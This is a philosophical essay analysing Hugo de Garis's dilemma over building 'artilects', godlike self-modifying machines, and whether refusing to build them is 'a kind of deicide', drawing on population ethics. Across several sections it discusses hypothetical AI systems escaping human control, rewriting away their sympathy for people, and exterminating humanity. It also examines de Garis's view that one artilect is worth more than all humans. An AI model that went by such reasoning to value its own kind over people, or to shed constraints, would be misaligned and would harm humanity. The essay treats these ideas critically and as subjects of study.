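# Deicide or gigadeath: Hugo de Garis's dilemma about building godlike machines

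## What did Hugo de Garis claim, and where does the dilemma come from?

Hugo de Garis is a retired Australian computer scientist who spent about two decades trying to build "artificial brains", large networks of simulated nerve cells meant to control robots. He argues that 21st-century technology will let people build machines vastly more intelligent than themselves, which he calls artilects, and that whether to build them will become the dominant question in world politics. He considers both choices terrible. Machines that powerful might exterminate humanity. In *The Artilect War*, a book manuscript, de Garis (2001) called refusing to build them "a kind of 'deicide'", the killing of a god. He also expects people to disagree about the choice so bitterly that they will go to war and kill billions.

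### The brain builder

De Garis was born in Sydney in 1947 and took degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics. He left Australia in his early twenties, tutored Cambridge undergraduates in mathematics and then worked for years in the computer industry. At forty he went back to university, in Brussels, for a doctorate in artificial intelligence. There he worked with genetic algorithms, programs that imitate natural selection. He generated about a hundred random strings of bits, used each string to set the connection strengths of a neural network with at most 16 neurons, and had each network control a set of simulated stick legs. He then copied the networks whose legs walked furthest, with small random changes, and discarded the rest. After hundreds of rounds the legs walked well.

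In the summer of 1992, an engineer told de Garis about a chip that a string of bits could rewire any number of times. De Garis realized that the string could serve as a chromosome, so that evolution would happen in the circuitry itself, at electronic speed. He called the idea evolvable hardware and regards himself as the father of the field that grew around it.

From 1993 de Garis worked at a laboratory in Kyoto, where he promised an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. By then he had the CAM-Brain Machine, a $500,000 computer that the engineer Michael Korkin had built for him in Colorado. It could evolve one neural circuit in a few seconds and had room for 75 million neurons. He admitted that the brain meant for it did not exist yet. He had moved to the Starlab laboratory in Brussels in 2000, and when Starlab went bankrupt the next year he became a professor at Utah State University.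 After 2006 he taught in China, at Wuhan and Xiamen, and directed a "China-Brain Project" with a grant of 3 million yuan (about $436,000). According to a biographical note at Singularity Weblog, he retired in 2010.

He offers this career as a reason to listen to him, but adds that his forecast does not depend on it, because somebody else would succeed in building a brain if he failed.

### What his words mean

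"Artilect" is short for "artificial intellect", and de Garis changed what he emphasized about artilects over the years. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) emphasized that nobody controlled them. He accepted that people would build intelligent machines that stayed obedient, but he didn't count those as artilects. An artilect can alter its own structure, test the alteration and keep what works. By 2001 he was stressing scale instead, describing an artilect as a machine of godlike intelligence, trillions of trillions of times above the human level. A typical example is a computer the size of an asteroid that redesigns itself as it runs. A household robot that sweeps the floor and makes conversation is an ancestor of that machine, though de Garis uses the term loosely enough to call the cleverer household products "early artilects".

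At the end of his lectures, de Garis asks the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe humanity out. He calls those who vote yes Cosmists, from "cosmos", and those who vote no Terrans, from "terra", the earth. Terrans hold that the risk of extermination falls to zero only if nobody ever builds an artilect. They need not object to all robots. A woman who is fond of her cleaning robot is a Terran if she wants the law to limit how clever later models may become.

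In de Garis's scheme, Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. Suppose a man has a few cubic millimetres of molecular computing material injected into his head. He looks the same, but by de Garis's reckoning almost all of his thinking now happens in the implant, and a Terran would see him as an artilect in human disguise. De Garis has wavered on how to classify such people, and in the 2001 glossary they are either a third category or a subgroup of the Cosmists.

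The artilect war is the war de Garis forecasts between two groups of human beings, the Terrans and the Cosmists, in the later 21st century. For example, a Terran government might bomb a Cosmist laboratory to stop an artilect from being built, and the Cosmists might fire back. An attack on human beings by finished artilects would instead be a "species dominance war", which de Garis thinks humans would have no chance of winning. The Terrans would therefore fight the artilect war before artilects exist, while they still have an opponent they might beat.

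Gigadeath means deaths in the billions, the toll de Garis expects from the artilect war. He puts the dead of the Second World War at 50 to 100 million, so a war would have to kill at least ten times as many people to cause gigadeath.

### The texts, from 1989 to 2025

De Garis wrote the first philosophical statement of the problem in May 1989, and the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* published it the following year. He thought very few nuclear physicists in the 1930s had considered what would follow from splitting the uranium atom, and he wanted artificial intelligence researchers to start worrying sooner. Unlike an atomic bomb, which has no intelligence, an artilect could change its own design, possibly including whatever made it sympathetic to people. People could not check the change beforehand, because understanding it would require a greater intellect than they have. De Garis also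 dismissed Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that oblige robots to protect and obey people, because a machine that makes random changes to itself may not keep the rules it started with. He saw no reason to expect mercy from artilects if they came to see people as people see mosquitoes or cattle.

So far this is only an argument for caution. The dilemma arises when he imagines that governments have banned artilects, or at least declared a moratorium, and asks whether the ban should last forever. He suggested, but only as a question, that humanity might have a moral duty to start the next major phase of evolution, and that failing to do so would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale. In this early version, the people who would agree are the first Cosmists, and their opponents are "Terras". He called the choice a "moral dilemma", and the political question behind it was who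 or what would be the planet's dominant species.

In 1990, de Garis already described both sides of the later argument, but he did not yet predict gigadeath. He expected a bitter conflict on a planetary and military scale but did not estimate how many people would die, and he mentioned billions of deaths only in a comparison with nuclear war. He also still thought the conflict might be avoided if spacecraft carried the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and take the consequences, though he granted that Terran politicians might fear the artilects' return.

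Eleven years later, de Garis no longer saw any escape from the war. He forecast "gigadeaths" in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), an essay for Ray Kurzweil's website dated 26 February. He now called the cosmic crime a cosmic tragedy and put a size on it, claiming that the first true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings. He did not want research to stop at once. He thought that for the next thirty years or so brain-like computers would be too useful to suppress, as cleaners, teachers and assistants to human experts, and that the choice would become urgent only afterwards.

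De Garis's book manuscript dates from the same year. He labelled it a second version, an American literary agent having turned down an earlier draft as "fantastical". He had also been pressing Peter Singer, the Princeton moral philosopher, to write a book on "artilect ethics". Singer replied that he could not decide whether to file de Garis's ideas under "total flake" or "genius ahead of his time". De Garis printed the reply in the manuscript because he thought it described his credibility problem fairly.

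Much of the manuscript consists of arguments that he expects each camp to use. The Cosmists get six:

- Human concerns are tiny beside the universe (the "big picture").
- Cosmism could serve as a religion that scientists can believe in.
- The prospect of building gods is overwhelmingly attractive.
- Human beings are born to strive, and will not leave such a thing undone.
- Too much of the world economy will depend on ever cleverer machines.
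- Rival armies will not dare to fall behind.

As de Garis notes, the last two differ from the rest because they have an effect whether or not anybody argues for them, so they are reasons to expect artilects more than reasons to want them.

De Garis starts the Terran case with self-defence. The law does not convict someone who kills to save her own life, and Terrans will apply the same rule to the species. He adds that they will fear what is alien, and that nobody will be able to measure the danger realistically. Engineers will have to evolve artilects, as he evolved his walking legs, because the circuits will be too complicated to design. They will then be unable to predict how the artilects behave, so a Cosmist who proposes an "acceptable" risk of extinction will have no way to check the figure.

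ETC Publications released the book in 2005 as *The Artilect War*, subtitled *Cosmists vs. Terrans*. De Garis's 2008 paper of the same name, written for a conference on artificial general intelligence (machines able to do whatever a human mind can do), summarizes the book's case and cites nothing else. It gives the six Cosmist arguments in the same order. The Cyborgs are now a third camp with their own arguments, and the Terrans add the objection that Cosmists are selfish because they risk the lives of people who never consented. The paper ends with an appeal to philosophers, most of whom, he thought, had not heard of the issue.

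In a 2025 talk, de Garis said humanity must either accept second place or ban artilects worldwide. He put the choice more plainly than before, but the alternatives were the same as in 1990, when he was already discussing a worldwide ban and the world government needed to enforce it.

### The deicide passage

The word "deicide" comes from the first chapter of the 2001 manuscript, shortly after de Garis confesses how torn he feels. It does not occur in the 1990 paper, the 2001 essay or the 2008 paper. In the chapter, he says the decision whether to build artilects has a binary answer. Anyone who chooses to build them accepts "the risk that they will wipe us out", while choosing not to build them is "the decision not to build gods, a kind of 'deicide ...".

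In de Garis's account, Terrans see a Cosmist as a "speciecidal monster", a killer of species, while Cosmists see Terrans as "deicidal monsters". He attributes these insults to the two camps, but he uses the hedged phrase "a kind of deicide" in his own voice.

In this passage, de Garis contrasts deicide with speciecide. Gigadeath appears several pages earlier in the chapter, as the number of people who die in the war between the camps. Humanity might suffer that war while trying to settle whether to build artilects. De Garis finds it most bitter that people would fight to avoid the risk of artilects annihilating the species, and very nearly annihilate it themselves. Framing the dilemma as a choice between deicide and gigadeath confuses the wrong of not building artilects with the deaths caused by fighting over whether to build them.

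De Garis does not always keep to this usage himself. In the Terran chapter, the Terrans protest that the Cosmists are gambling with billions of lives and risking "gigadeath" and the possible extermination of the species. There the word also covers deaths at the hands of artilects. But he does not contrast it with deicide there either, and "deicide" has no entry in the glossary, which includes "homebots" and "smartilect". When he sums up the Cosmist case in the last chapter, he again calls the loss a tragedy.

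He does repeat the slogan "Do we build gods, or do we build our potential exterminators?" It closes the first and last chapters, supplies the essay's title, and appears again in 2008. It is slightly off as a statement of the dilemma because both halves describe building. They give the Cosmist and Terran views of the same machine but omit the option of not building it, which is the choice that draws the charge of deicide.

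### The dilemma in numbered premises

De Garis never sets the argument out formally. The version below combines what he says in the 1990 paper and the two texts of 2001. Numbers 1 to 7 make up the moral dilemma, with 7 as its conclusion, and 8 to 10 the forecast of war. The forecast does not depend on 4 and 6 being true, because people will fight over artilects if enough of them believe both claims.

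1. The technology of this century will make it possible to build artilects.
2. Humanity will either build them or not build them, and no third course (turning people into cyborgs, or sending the Cosmists into space) avoids the choice.
3. Nobody can be certain that artilects, once built, would let human beings live.
4. To build artilects is therefore to accept a risk of human extinction, and whoever accepts that risk is "speciecidal".
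5. An artilect would be a godlike being, worth more than the whole of humanity.
6. To decide against building artilects is therefore to keep gods from existing, which is "a kind of deicide".
7. So humanity does something monstrous whichever way it decides: it gambles with its own extinction, or it commits a kind of deicide.
8. People will divide in large numbers between the two answers, and each camp will find the other's answer monstrous enough to kill for.
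9. A major war with the weapons of the late 21st century would kill billions of people.
10. So the dispute over artilects will very probably end in gigadeath.

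## Which side does de Garis take?

De Garis says he is a Cosmist, although he has spent decades warning the public about what Cosmists want to do. His position affects how to read the argument that an artilect would be worth more than humanity and that refusing to build one is a kind of deicide. If he is a Cosmist, he believes this himself, but if he is undecided, he is only reporting what one camp will think.

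### What he has said about himself

For about ten years, de Garis presented the case for each camp and declined to choose. The 1990 paper, which leaves open whether there is a duty to build artilects, is from that period. His friends eventually called him a hypocrite because he expected others to pick a side. De Garis thought the complaint was fair and picked one. In the 2001 manuscript, he wrote, "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist."

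He qualified this almost at once, explaining that he isn't completely Cosmist. A complete Cosmist, he said, would quietly build brains instead of alarming people, and part of him is Terran. He would be proud to go down in history as the father of the artificial brain, but he is horrified that he might be remembered as the "father of gigadeath". The Nazis gassed his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, which he says gives him some emotional understanding of genocide. He sums himself up as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist.

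The public half of that description is doubtful, because de Garis has published his Cosmist views. In the chapter about his life and work, he says his ultimate goal is for humanity, or at least part of it, to go Cosmist and build artilects, and he regrets that he won't live to see it. He also calls Cosmism a new ideology and says he learned how to push an ideology to the media in the 1980s, when he campaigned for "men's liberation" and made more than 150 media appearances.

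In his February 2001 essay, de Garis asks himself which of the two he is and answers "I'm both", but what follows leans toward building artilects. He writes that the end of the human species would be a smaller tragedy to him than never seeing artilects born, because he puts enormous value on a single artilect. He concedes that this sounds monstrous and that in human terms it is, but he doesn't take it back.

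He later became vaguer. Nason (2007), in *Hugo de Garis*, asked him why he kept building brains if the consequences were so dire. De Garis replied by describing how "a strong Cosmist" would think about trading human lives for artilects, but didn't say whether he was one. In the 2008 paper, de Garis counted himself among the many people who are "highly ambivalent", awed by what artilects could become and horrified by the thought of the war. Bruno Bayley raised the same point in an undated interview for *Vice*, while de Garis was still building an artificial brain. De Garis said it would be tragic if humanity froze its development at the present level. When Bayley asked about the downside, he said that humanity might die out, either in the war or because artilects decided that oxygen was bad for their circuits, but he didn't say which prospect was worse.

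The latest evidence comes from a 90-minute video interview. According to the summary in Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), posted on 10 June, de Garis "personally remains torn" between admiring the grandeur of minds beyond the human and recognizing the danger to human beings. He also doubts that people can guarantee lasting control over machines that keep improving themselves. The summary does not quote him, so "torn" may not be his own word. It is still decent evidence that he has not abandoned either side, though it only weakly supports any more exact account of his position.

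### What "torn" could mean

A person can be torn between two options because she doesn't know which moral view is right, or because she is sure that two things matter and she can't have both. She may also have made up her mind and still hate her decision. De Garis could have expressed the same anguish to his friends in any of these cases.

Philosophers call it moral uncertainty when someone doesn't know which moral view is right, as opposed to not knowing the facts. Someone might know exactly how much a pig suffers on a farm and still be unsure how much its suffering counts. Similarly, de Garis could know the exact chance that artilects would exterminate humanity and still not know whether their existence would be worth that risk. His ten years of indecision and the open question in the 1990 paper both look like moral uncertainty. His 2001 texts don't, because there he says he cannot know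 how artilects would treat people, which is a question of fact, but he answers the moral question and even gives a number.

Given that number, moral uncertainty might not leave de Garis torn. On one well-known proposal, a person who is unsure between moral views should weight the stakes under each view by how likely she thinks that view is to be true. Suppose de Garis gave his own valuation, a trillion trillion trillion people to one artilect, only one chance in a trillion trillion of being correct. An artilect would still count for a trillion people, more than a hundred times the number now alive. The proposal would therefore favour building it even if humanity were sure to die. Many philosophers reject the proposal, partly because it assumes that views as different as Cosmism and Terranism can measure value on the same scale.

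The claim that de Garis recognizes two values is easier to defend, since in the essay he feels responsible both for the survival of the human species and for the creation of artilects. But a person can recognize two values and think one is far greater, just as a surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life does not think the leg is worthless. De Garis calls human extinction a tragedy but considers the loss of the artilects a greater one, so he has decided between those two outcomes.

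That ranking is the best evidence that he made up his mind and dislikes the result. He describes his Terran side mostly in terms of feelings. He is terrified, he lies awake, and he fears for his grandchildren. Often he fears the war, but a convinced Cosmist has good reason to dread it too, since it would kill billions of people and might leave nobody to build an artilect. His fear of becoming the "father of gigadeath" therefore doesn't show that he doubts Cosmism.

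The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "Ethical Consistency" (1965) that feelings like these need not be a sign of confusion. Someone who discovers that one of two conflicting beliefs is false drops it and has nothing to regret, but Williams thought conflicts between obligations were different. He discussed Agamemnon, the Greek commander who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon may think he acted for the best and still feel terrible, because his duty to his daughter did not disappear when he acted against it. Williams criticized moral theories that treat the overridden obligation as if it had never existed.

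If Williams is right, de Garis can believe that humanity should take the risk and still be horrified by it, and a Cosmist who felt nothing would be missing something. But the horror may then be how de Garis registers what he still owes to the people who would die, which makes it harder to treat as a mere mood that accompanies a settled judgement. Unlike Agamemnon, who regrets something he has done, de Garis dreads something that nobody has done yet and that he might help to prevent, so his horror can still give him a reason to act.

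De Garis considers the loss of the artilects the greater tragedy, but he does not act on that ranking alone. He says he wrote the manuscript because humanity should have the chance to stop the Cosmists before their work gets too advanced, "if that is what most human beings choose". By his ranking, it is a mistake to help people do this. Giving them the chance makes sense only if he also believes that people should have a say in a risk to their own lives, even when he thinks they will choose badly. He never weighs this separate value, consent, against the loss of the artilects. It may not matter very much to him, since he would be content for only part of humanity to go Cosmist, and that part need not be a majority.

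My best reading, then, would be too tidy if it made him simply a Cosmist with a bad conscience.

By 2001 de Garis had decided which outcome would be worse, but not whether anyone may impose the risk on people who refuse it. His later remarks are too vague to show whether he still holds even that judgment about the outcomes.

### Can a Cosmist warn the public?

De Garis thought that a "true Cosmist" would keep quiet, but this doesn't follow from his definition of a Cosmist, which has nothing to do with secrecy. A Cosmist can want artilects and still refuse to have them built by stealth, just as someone can want her country to join a union and still insist on a referendum she may lose. A Cosmist can't refuse if she thinks nothing else matters beside artilects, and de Garis comes close to thinking this whenever he compares their value with that of human beings.

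A Cosmist might also warn people for reasons other than consent. Publicity can win converts, and de Garis found far more Cosmists in his audiences than the tenth he had expected. He also wrote in the essay that the rise of the artilect is probably inevitable. If it is, a warning would do the Cosmists' cause very little harm, but it wouldn't give humanity much of a choice either.

Some people who heard the warning doubted that he meant it. Moss (2000), who had watched a short Discovery Channel documentary about him that June, reported in the mailing-list post *Hugo de Garis* that de Garis had accepted the description "some sort of Frankenstein". Yudkowsky (2000), who later became one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, replied that de Garis seemed to enjoy looking concerned in front of cameras. He saw "no visible sign" that de Garis cared about preventing the disaster he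 foresaw. A television programme cannot settle whether de Garis was sincere, and the passage about Auschwitz does not read like a pose. Yudkowsky's better point was that the remedies were hopelessly unrealistic. De Garis himself admits that he has found no realistic way to avoid the war.

*Re: Hugo de Garis* (Moss, 2000) quotes Anders Sandberg, who worried that de Garis might be worsening the problem by setting up a cartoonish conflict in advance. This objection is serious on de Garis's own account of the war, in which the Terrans strike because they fear the Cosmists, and the Cosmists arm because they expect the strike. De Garis could have warned people that artilects might be dangerous without telling them that their opponents would try to kill them. Sandberg nevertheless gave him credit for thinking ahead. Whitby (2000) wrote about the duty of AI researchers to encourage public scrutiny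 of their work. He congratulated de Garis and two others on starting a debate and asked for a little more reason in it.

### Building brains while warning against them

On the first page of the manuscript, de Garis imagines a reader asking why he doesn't stop. He first answers that the prospect of building godlike creatures fills him with religious awe. This explains why he continued, but it gives the people he might endanger no reason to accept his decision.

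He offers them a better reason, which is that he expected decades of useful robots to come first. He thought humanity should be ready to decide whether to keep building artificial brains once they threatened to become much smarter than people, perhaps very quickly. He wanted the discussion to begin well before then, so that the public would understand what it was deciding.

Useful machines become harder to give up. Given the economic and military pressures he expected, de Garis found it difficult to imagine what could stop the industry except a mass political movement. If he was right, the public he wanted to consult after thirty years of building would find it harder to refuse than the public of 2001 would have. "Build now and decide later" therefore needs some way to ensure that the public can still refuse later, such as an enforceable limit on how intelligent machines may become. He thought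 it unlikely that a world state able to enforce such a limit would exist within the next few decades.

De Garis's point that somebody else would succeed if he failed would be a better excuse for someone doing routine work. He wanted to found the field, to build a new generation of brain-building machine every four or five years, and for Japan, America, Europe and China to spend billions on national projects. A researcher trying to speed up a whole field cannot also argue that it would move just as fast without him.

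Ben Goertzel's profile *Hugo de Garis*, written around 2001, compares de Garis with two other technologists who had issued public warnings, Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems and the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier. Joy and Lanier worked on technologies only indirectly related to the ones they feared, whereas de Garis was building what he warned about. Goertzel, himself an AI researcher, called him a "mass of contradictions" but admired his courage in facing questions that most of his colleagues avoided. De Garis told him that, as a pioneer of the field, he felt a strong moral obligation to start the discussion. That obligation is real, and a builder who warns people treats them better than one who keeps quiet, but meeting it does not by itself entitle de Garis to go on building.

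In practice his work seems to have added little to the danger. He had hoped for much more, but he missed his target of a billion neurons by 2001. *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012) reports that in retirement he turned to studying and teaching advanced mathematics and physics. He retired before the decision was due, since the thirty-year timetable in his 2001 essay puts it at about 2031.

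## Can refusing to build a god count as killing one?

Refusing to build a god is not killing one in the ordinary sense of the word. Killing requires a victim who is already alive, and an artilect that nobody builds is never alive. Similarly, a couple who decide not to have a child have not killed one.

Older uses of "deicide" don't help de Garis, because they referred to a god people already believed in. Christian writers used the word for the crucifixion of Jesus, and for centuries they used it to accuse the Jews as a people. The accusers believed that Jesus was God and that he had died. When Nietzsche had a madman announce in 1882 that people had killed God, he meant a god whom Europeans had believed in for more than a thousand years.

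Literal deicide could happen in the future de Garis describes, because he expects Terrans to want to destroy finished artilects, as well as cyborgs. He also asks whether it would be murder to switch off a computer into which neuroscientists had copied a human brain. All of these cases involve minds that are already running, whereas a Terran who votes against building artilects doesn't switch anything off.

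Still, de Garis wrote "a kind of deicide", so he may have meant a wrong that only resembles killing. Perhaps Terrans would wrong the artilect by denying it a life. Perhaps they would wrong nobody but leave the world much worse than it could have been. Or perhaps humanity has a duty to carry evolution further, which Terrans would be neglecting.

### Does the unbuilt artilect have a complaint?

Even if an artilect would enjoy its existence, the Terrans don't deprive it of that enjoyment by refusing to build it, because it never exists.

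*Utilitarianism and New Generations* (Narveson, 1967) made this point about children. Critics had objected that utilitarians, who want to promote happiness, must think people are obliged to have as many happy children as possible. Narveson replied that non-existent people "are not just a special kind of people". If the name in "Hiram Jones ought to be born" refers to somebody, he is born at some time or other, and there is nothing left to decide. If it refers to nobody, the sentence isn't about anyone. Parents can sensibly ask whether to have a child, but not whether to benefit Hiram by having him.

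Narveson also argued that being conceived doesn't make a child happier, because she had no earlier life in which she was less happy. He compared the mistake of thinking otherwise to a trick by the king of an imaginary country, Fervia. The king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon rise, because a city of very happy Martians is about to join the country. The average does go up, but none of the original Fervians is any happier.

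Narveson was relying on a person-affecting view, according to which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. He later summed up his position in a line that Broome (2005) quotes: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and says he shares it.

Most people also think it wrong to have a child who is certain to be miserable. Philosophers call the combination the procreation asymmetry. A child's future misery counts against creating her, but her future happiness doesn't count in favour. Narveson's explanation was that a duty to relieve suffering is owed to each person who suffers, so nobody can break it unless such a person exists. Parents who knowingly have a miserable child create someone they will then fail, whereas if they have no child, there is nobody for them to fail. Similarly, we should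 keep the promises we make but needn't make as many as we can.

If Narveson's reasoning extends to artilects, a Terran wrongs no artilect by refusing to build one. If engineers could foresee that an artilect would suffer, they could even have a duty, for its own sake, not to build it. Refusal might still wrong people who are alive now, if an artilect would have cured their diseases, but their complaint would be about what the Terran ban did to human beings.

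Treating unbuilt artilects as victims raises another problem. Anyone who turns an asteroid into one artilect leaves unbuilt all the others that could have been made from it. If each of those were a victim, a Cosmist would commit deicide countless times by building a single god.

Jeff McMahan, an Oxford philosopher and the best-known critic of the asymmetry, rejects the assumption that a benefit must leave someone better off than she would otherwise have been. *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* distinguishes two kinds of benefit. A benefit is comparative if going without it would have been worse for the person, as when a doctor cures a patient, and noncomparative if going without it would not have been worse for her. A good life is a noncomparative benefit to the child who gets it, since "there is no one for whom never existing could be worse". In *Causing People to Exist and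 Saving People's Lives*, McMahan (2013) argues that there is a moral reason to confer noncomparative benefits.

McMahan keeps part of the asymmetry. He argues in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist* that the strict version rests on an ad hoc claim about how the good and bad parts of a life have value. He finds it more plausible that harming matters more than benefiting. *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (McMahan 2024), a reply to the philosopher Christopher Belshaw, concludes that there is a reason to create well-off individuals, but that it is weaker than the reason not to create equally badly-off ones.

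This gives the Cosmist a reason to build an artilect for the artilect's own sake. But if nobody builds it, there is no victim, because the absence of a noncomparative benefit is by definition worse for no one. Philosophers still disagree about the asymmetry itself. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends the strict version, while Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, thinks every attempt to defend it has failed. Even if Pummer is right, the unbuilt artilect would have no complaint, because he thinks that by not adding happy people we lose a better world.

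### A loss to nobody

A Cosmist could therefore drop the claim that refusing to build artilects has a victim, and argue instead that a world without them is worse. This argument appeals to impersonal value, which makes an outcome better even if it is better for nobody. It conflicts with the person-affecting idea that "what is bad must be bad for someone". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes this wording from the British philosopher Derek Parfit.

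Parfit stated the idea in order to attack it. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, a reply to Narveson and Peter Singer, he imagined a woman who wants to become pregnant at once but has an illness that would handicap any child she conceived now. If she waited two months, the illness would pass and she would have a healthy child. Suppose she doesn't wait, and has a son, Tom, whose life is harder than most but well worth living. Has she harmed him?

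Tom can't say that he would have been healthy if his mother had waited. Two months later, a different egg and sperm would have met, and she would have had another child, say Anna, as different from Tom as an ordinary sister. Tom could only have existed with the handicap. Parfit compares his mother to a surgeon who removes a leg to save a patient's life, which doesn't harm the patient in any morally relevant sense. A person-affecting principle therefore gives no ground for criticizing her on Tom's account. Most people still think she should have waited, and this conflict is called the non-identity problem.

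Whole societies face the same problem. Parfit describes a policy that makes life slightly better for three generations and much worse for several later ones. Because the policy affects who marries whom and when they conceive, the people born in the bad years would never have existed without it. It therefore leaves none of them worse off, and it benefits the people alive at the start. A person-affecting principle favours the policy and gives no weight to the later collapse, a result Parfit calls indefensible.

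If he is right, Terrans can't end the argument by pointing out that nobody would miss the artilects, because a loss can matter even when nobody suffers it. But Tom's mother was choosing which child to have, while humanity is choosing whether to have an artilect at all. Someone can think she ought to have waited for Anna without thinking she was obliged to have any child. The non-identity problem shows that a choice can be bad without being worse for anyone, but not that declining to add a happy being is bad.

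A Cosmist can get that result from the total view, on which the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart leaned this way. He imagined one universe with a million happy beings and another with two million equally happy ones, and couldn't help preferring the second. Narveson answered that the size of a population is a matter of taste, except where it affects how well people's lives go. He concluded that, at least on utilitarian grounds, a universe with people in it is not morally better in itself than one without.

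Terrans should hesitate to borrow that answer. If Narveson is right, human extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people it kills, and the loss doesn't include the generations who would have followed. But Terrans surely also want to preserve the species, which consists mostly of people who do not exist yet. A Terran who mourns those unborn generations has accepted that it can be bad for beings never to exist, so she can't dismiss the artilects merely because they don't exist.

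It is also hard to define "neutral." Suppose humanity could build no artilect, an artilect with a mediocre life, or the same artilect with a splendid life. If "neutral" means that adding the artilect leaves the world exactly as good as before, then the world is equally good whichever life the artilect has. That can't be right, because the splendid life is better for the same artilect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Broome later rejected this formulation, though he found the intuition appealing.

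Singer, whom de Garis later pressed for a book on artilect ethics, had looked for a middle way. He wanted to care about future people without being obliged to add more of them. According to Parfit, one of his proposals was to compare two populations by looking only at the best-off people in each, up to the number who would exist in either case. Parfit showed that this leads in a circle, which some invented numbers make easier to see:

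- Population A has 10 people, each with a wellbeing of 100.
- Population B has 20 people, 10 at 101 and 10 at 81.
- Population C has 40 people, 10 at 95, 10 at 89 and 20 at 60.

B beats A, because B's best-off 10 people are at 101. C beats B, because C's best-off 20 average 92 and B's 20 average 91. But A beats C, because C's best-off 10 are only at 95. Parfit thought a moral principle should at least not rank things in a circle like this.

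The total view avoids the circle but has its own problem, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total wellbeing of one trillion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a wellbeing of 1 each, have a total of two trillion. On the total view the second world is better, even if it includes everyone from the first world and they are much worse off. Some philosophers deny that this is repugnant, or think that nearly every credible theory leads to something like it.

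Every known theory of population ethics has serious problems, so a Cosmist may reasonably hold that the world would be worse without artilects. On that view, refusing to build them would be a loss, but the Cosmist still has to explain why anyone has a duty to prevent it.

### A duty to continue evolution

One possible explanation is the duty to continue evolution that de Garis raised in 1990, when he wondered whether refusal would be a cosmic "crime". If there is such a duty, Terrans would be wrong to refuse even though their refusal has no victim.

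Evolution cannot impose the duty just by having happened. Single cells gave rise to animals, and apes to human beings, but nothing follows from that alone about what people ought to do next. De Garis seems to accept a similar point at the end of his chapter on technology, where he warns that "can does not imply ought", meaning that the possibility of building artilects doesn't show that anybody should. The direction evolution has taken so far doesn't imply "ought" either. Evolution has also produced parasites, and by de Garis's count more than 99% of all species have died out, but nobody infers a duty to breed parasites or to help species disappear.

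Biological lineages branch, and bacteria still thrive alongside animals, but Cosmists describe evolution as a ladder with the artilect on the next rung, which makes the step look like natural progress. In 1990 de Garis himself wrote that quality, in a biological context, means increased survivability. By that measure, a species that builds its own possible exterminators is hardly improving. He could answer that he cares about intelligence rather than survival, but then the duty depends on the value of intelligence rather than on evolution.

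De Garis also argues from human nature that natural selection favoured apes and early humans who explored, because they learned about their surroundings faster, so people inherited an urge to push at limits. He predicts that people in a rich and peaceful world would grow bored, and that under a Terran ban many would be "just itching to climb up the evolutionary ladder". He may be right, and that is a reason to expect Cosmists, but people also inherit aggressive urges and have no duty to act on them. De Garis even thinks it will be "almost impossible not to go Cosmist", in which case hardly anyone would refuse to build the machines and so be open to the charge of deicide.

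Banning artilects may not be a crime on a cosmic scale, either. A ban would stop people from building one kind of machine, while humans would keep evolving at their usual slow pace. In the same manuscript, de Garis considers it almost certain that countless other civilizations have evolved and built artilects. If so, godlike machines already exist elsewhere, and a Terran victory would only prevent them from being built on Earth. A believer in the total view could still regret every missing artilect, but evolution beyond the human level would not depend on humanity's decision.

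### The visitor and the bacteria

De Garis explains why he is a Cosmist at heart with a story in which the reader is an extraterrestrial with godlike technology. You arrive on Earth three billion years ago, when the only living things are single-celled bacteria. You alter the DNA of every bacterium at once so that none of their descendants can ever become multicellular. Plants, animals and humans will never exist, so there will be no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth Symphony.

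De Garis asks whether that is a tragedy. He grants that the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria", which they ate in enormous numbers. He then asks what artilects will produce that compares with Beethoven's Ninth, if people build them and billions of people die as a result. He says people are too dumb to know, just as a mouse can't study general relativity.

Many readers will feel that the visitor has done something terrible. Anyone who feels this has already moved partly away from the person-affecting view, because the act isn't worse for Einstein, who never exists, and the bacteria are, if anything, better off. So this reaction is evidence that people believe in impersonal value.

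It would be better evidence if the readers weren't all beneficiaries. Everyone who hears the story exists because no such visitor came, and it is hard to think calmly about a world without many-celled life when we and everyone we love would be missing from it too. Narveson noticed the same bias in people who prefer a universe with people in it partly because they couldn't occupy the other one. A beneficiary can still be right that something was good. But in the choice about artilects, humans are in the position of the bacteria, and they can't count on the outcome being worth it for them.

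The story is a poor parallel because de Garis weighs Beethoven against bacteria that have nothing to lose. A bacterium has no plans, doesn't dread being eaten and doesn't worry about its descendants. In a closer parallel, the visitor would arrive only three hundred thousand years ago and find an earlier human species whose members love their children. Our own ancestors would exterminate them unless the visitor intervened. The reader's existence would still depend on the visitor not intervening, but it would no longer be obvious that this was the right choice.

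The visitor in the story also interferes by blocking complex life that is already on its way, whereas Terrans only decline to build artilects, which won't exist unless somebody builds them. A closer parallel would be a visitor who finds bacteria that will never evolve further on their own, could use the wand to start them evolving, and leaves without doing so. Few people would call that a crime, though some might regret it.

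De Garis has a partial answer to this, which is that Terrans would do more than abstain. They would use the law, and eventually force, to stop Cosmists from building artilects. But this would interfere with the Cosmists, who exist and can complain on their own behalf. Whether Terrans may coerce them depends on how much liberty people have to endanger one another. A fight among humans over building artilects doesn't make the artilects victims.

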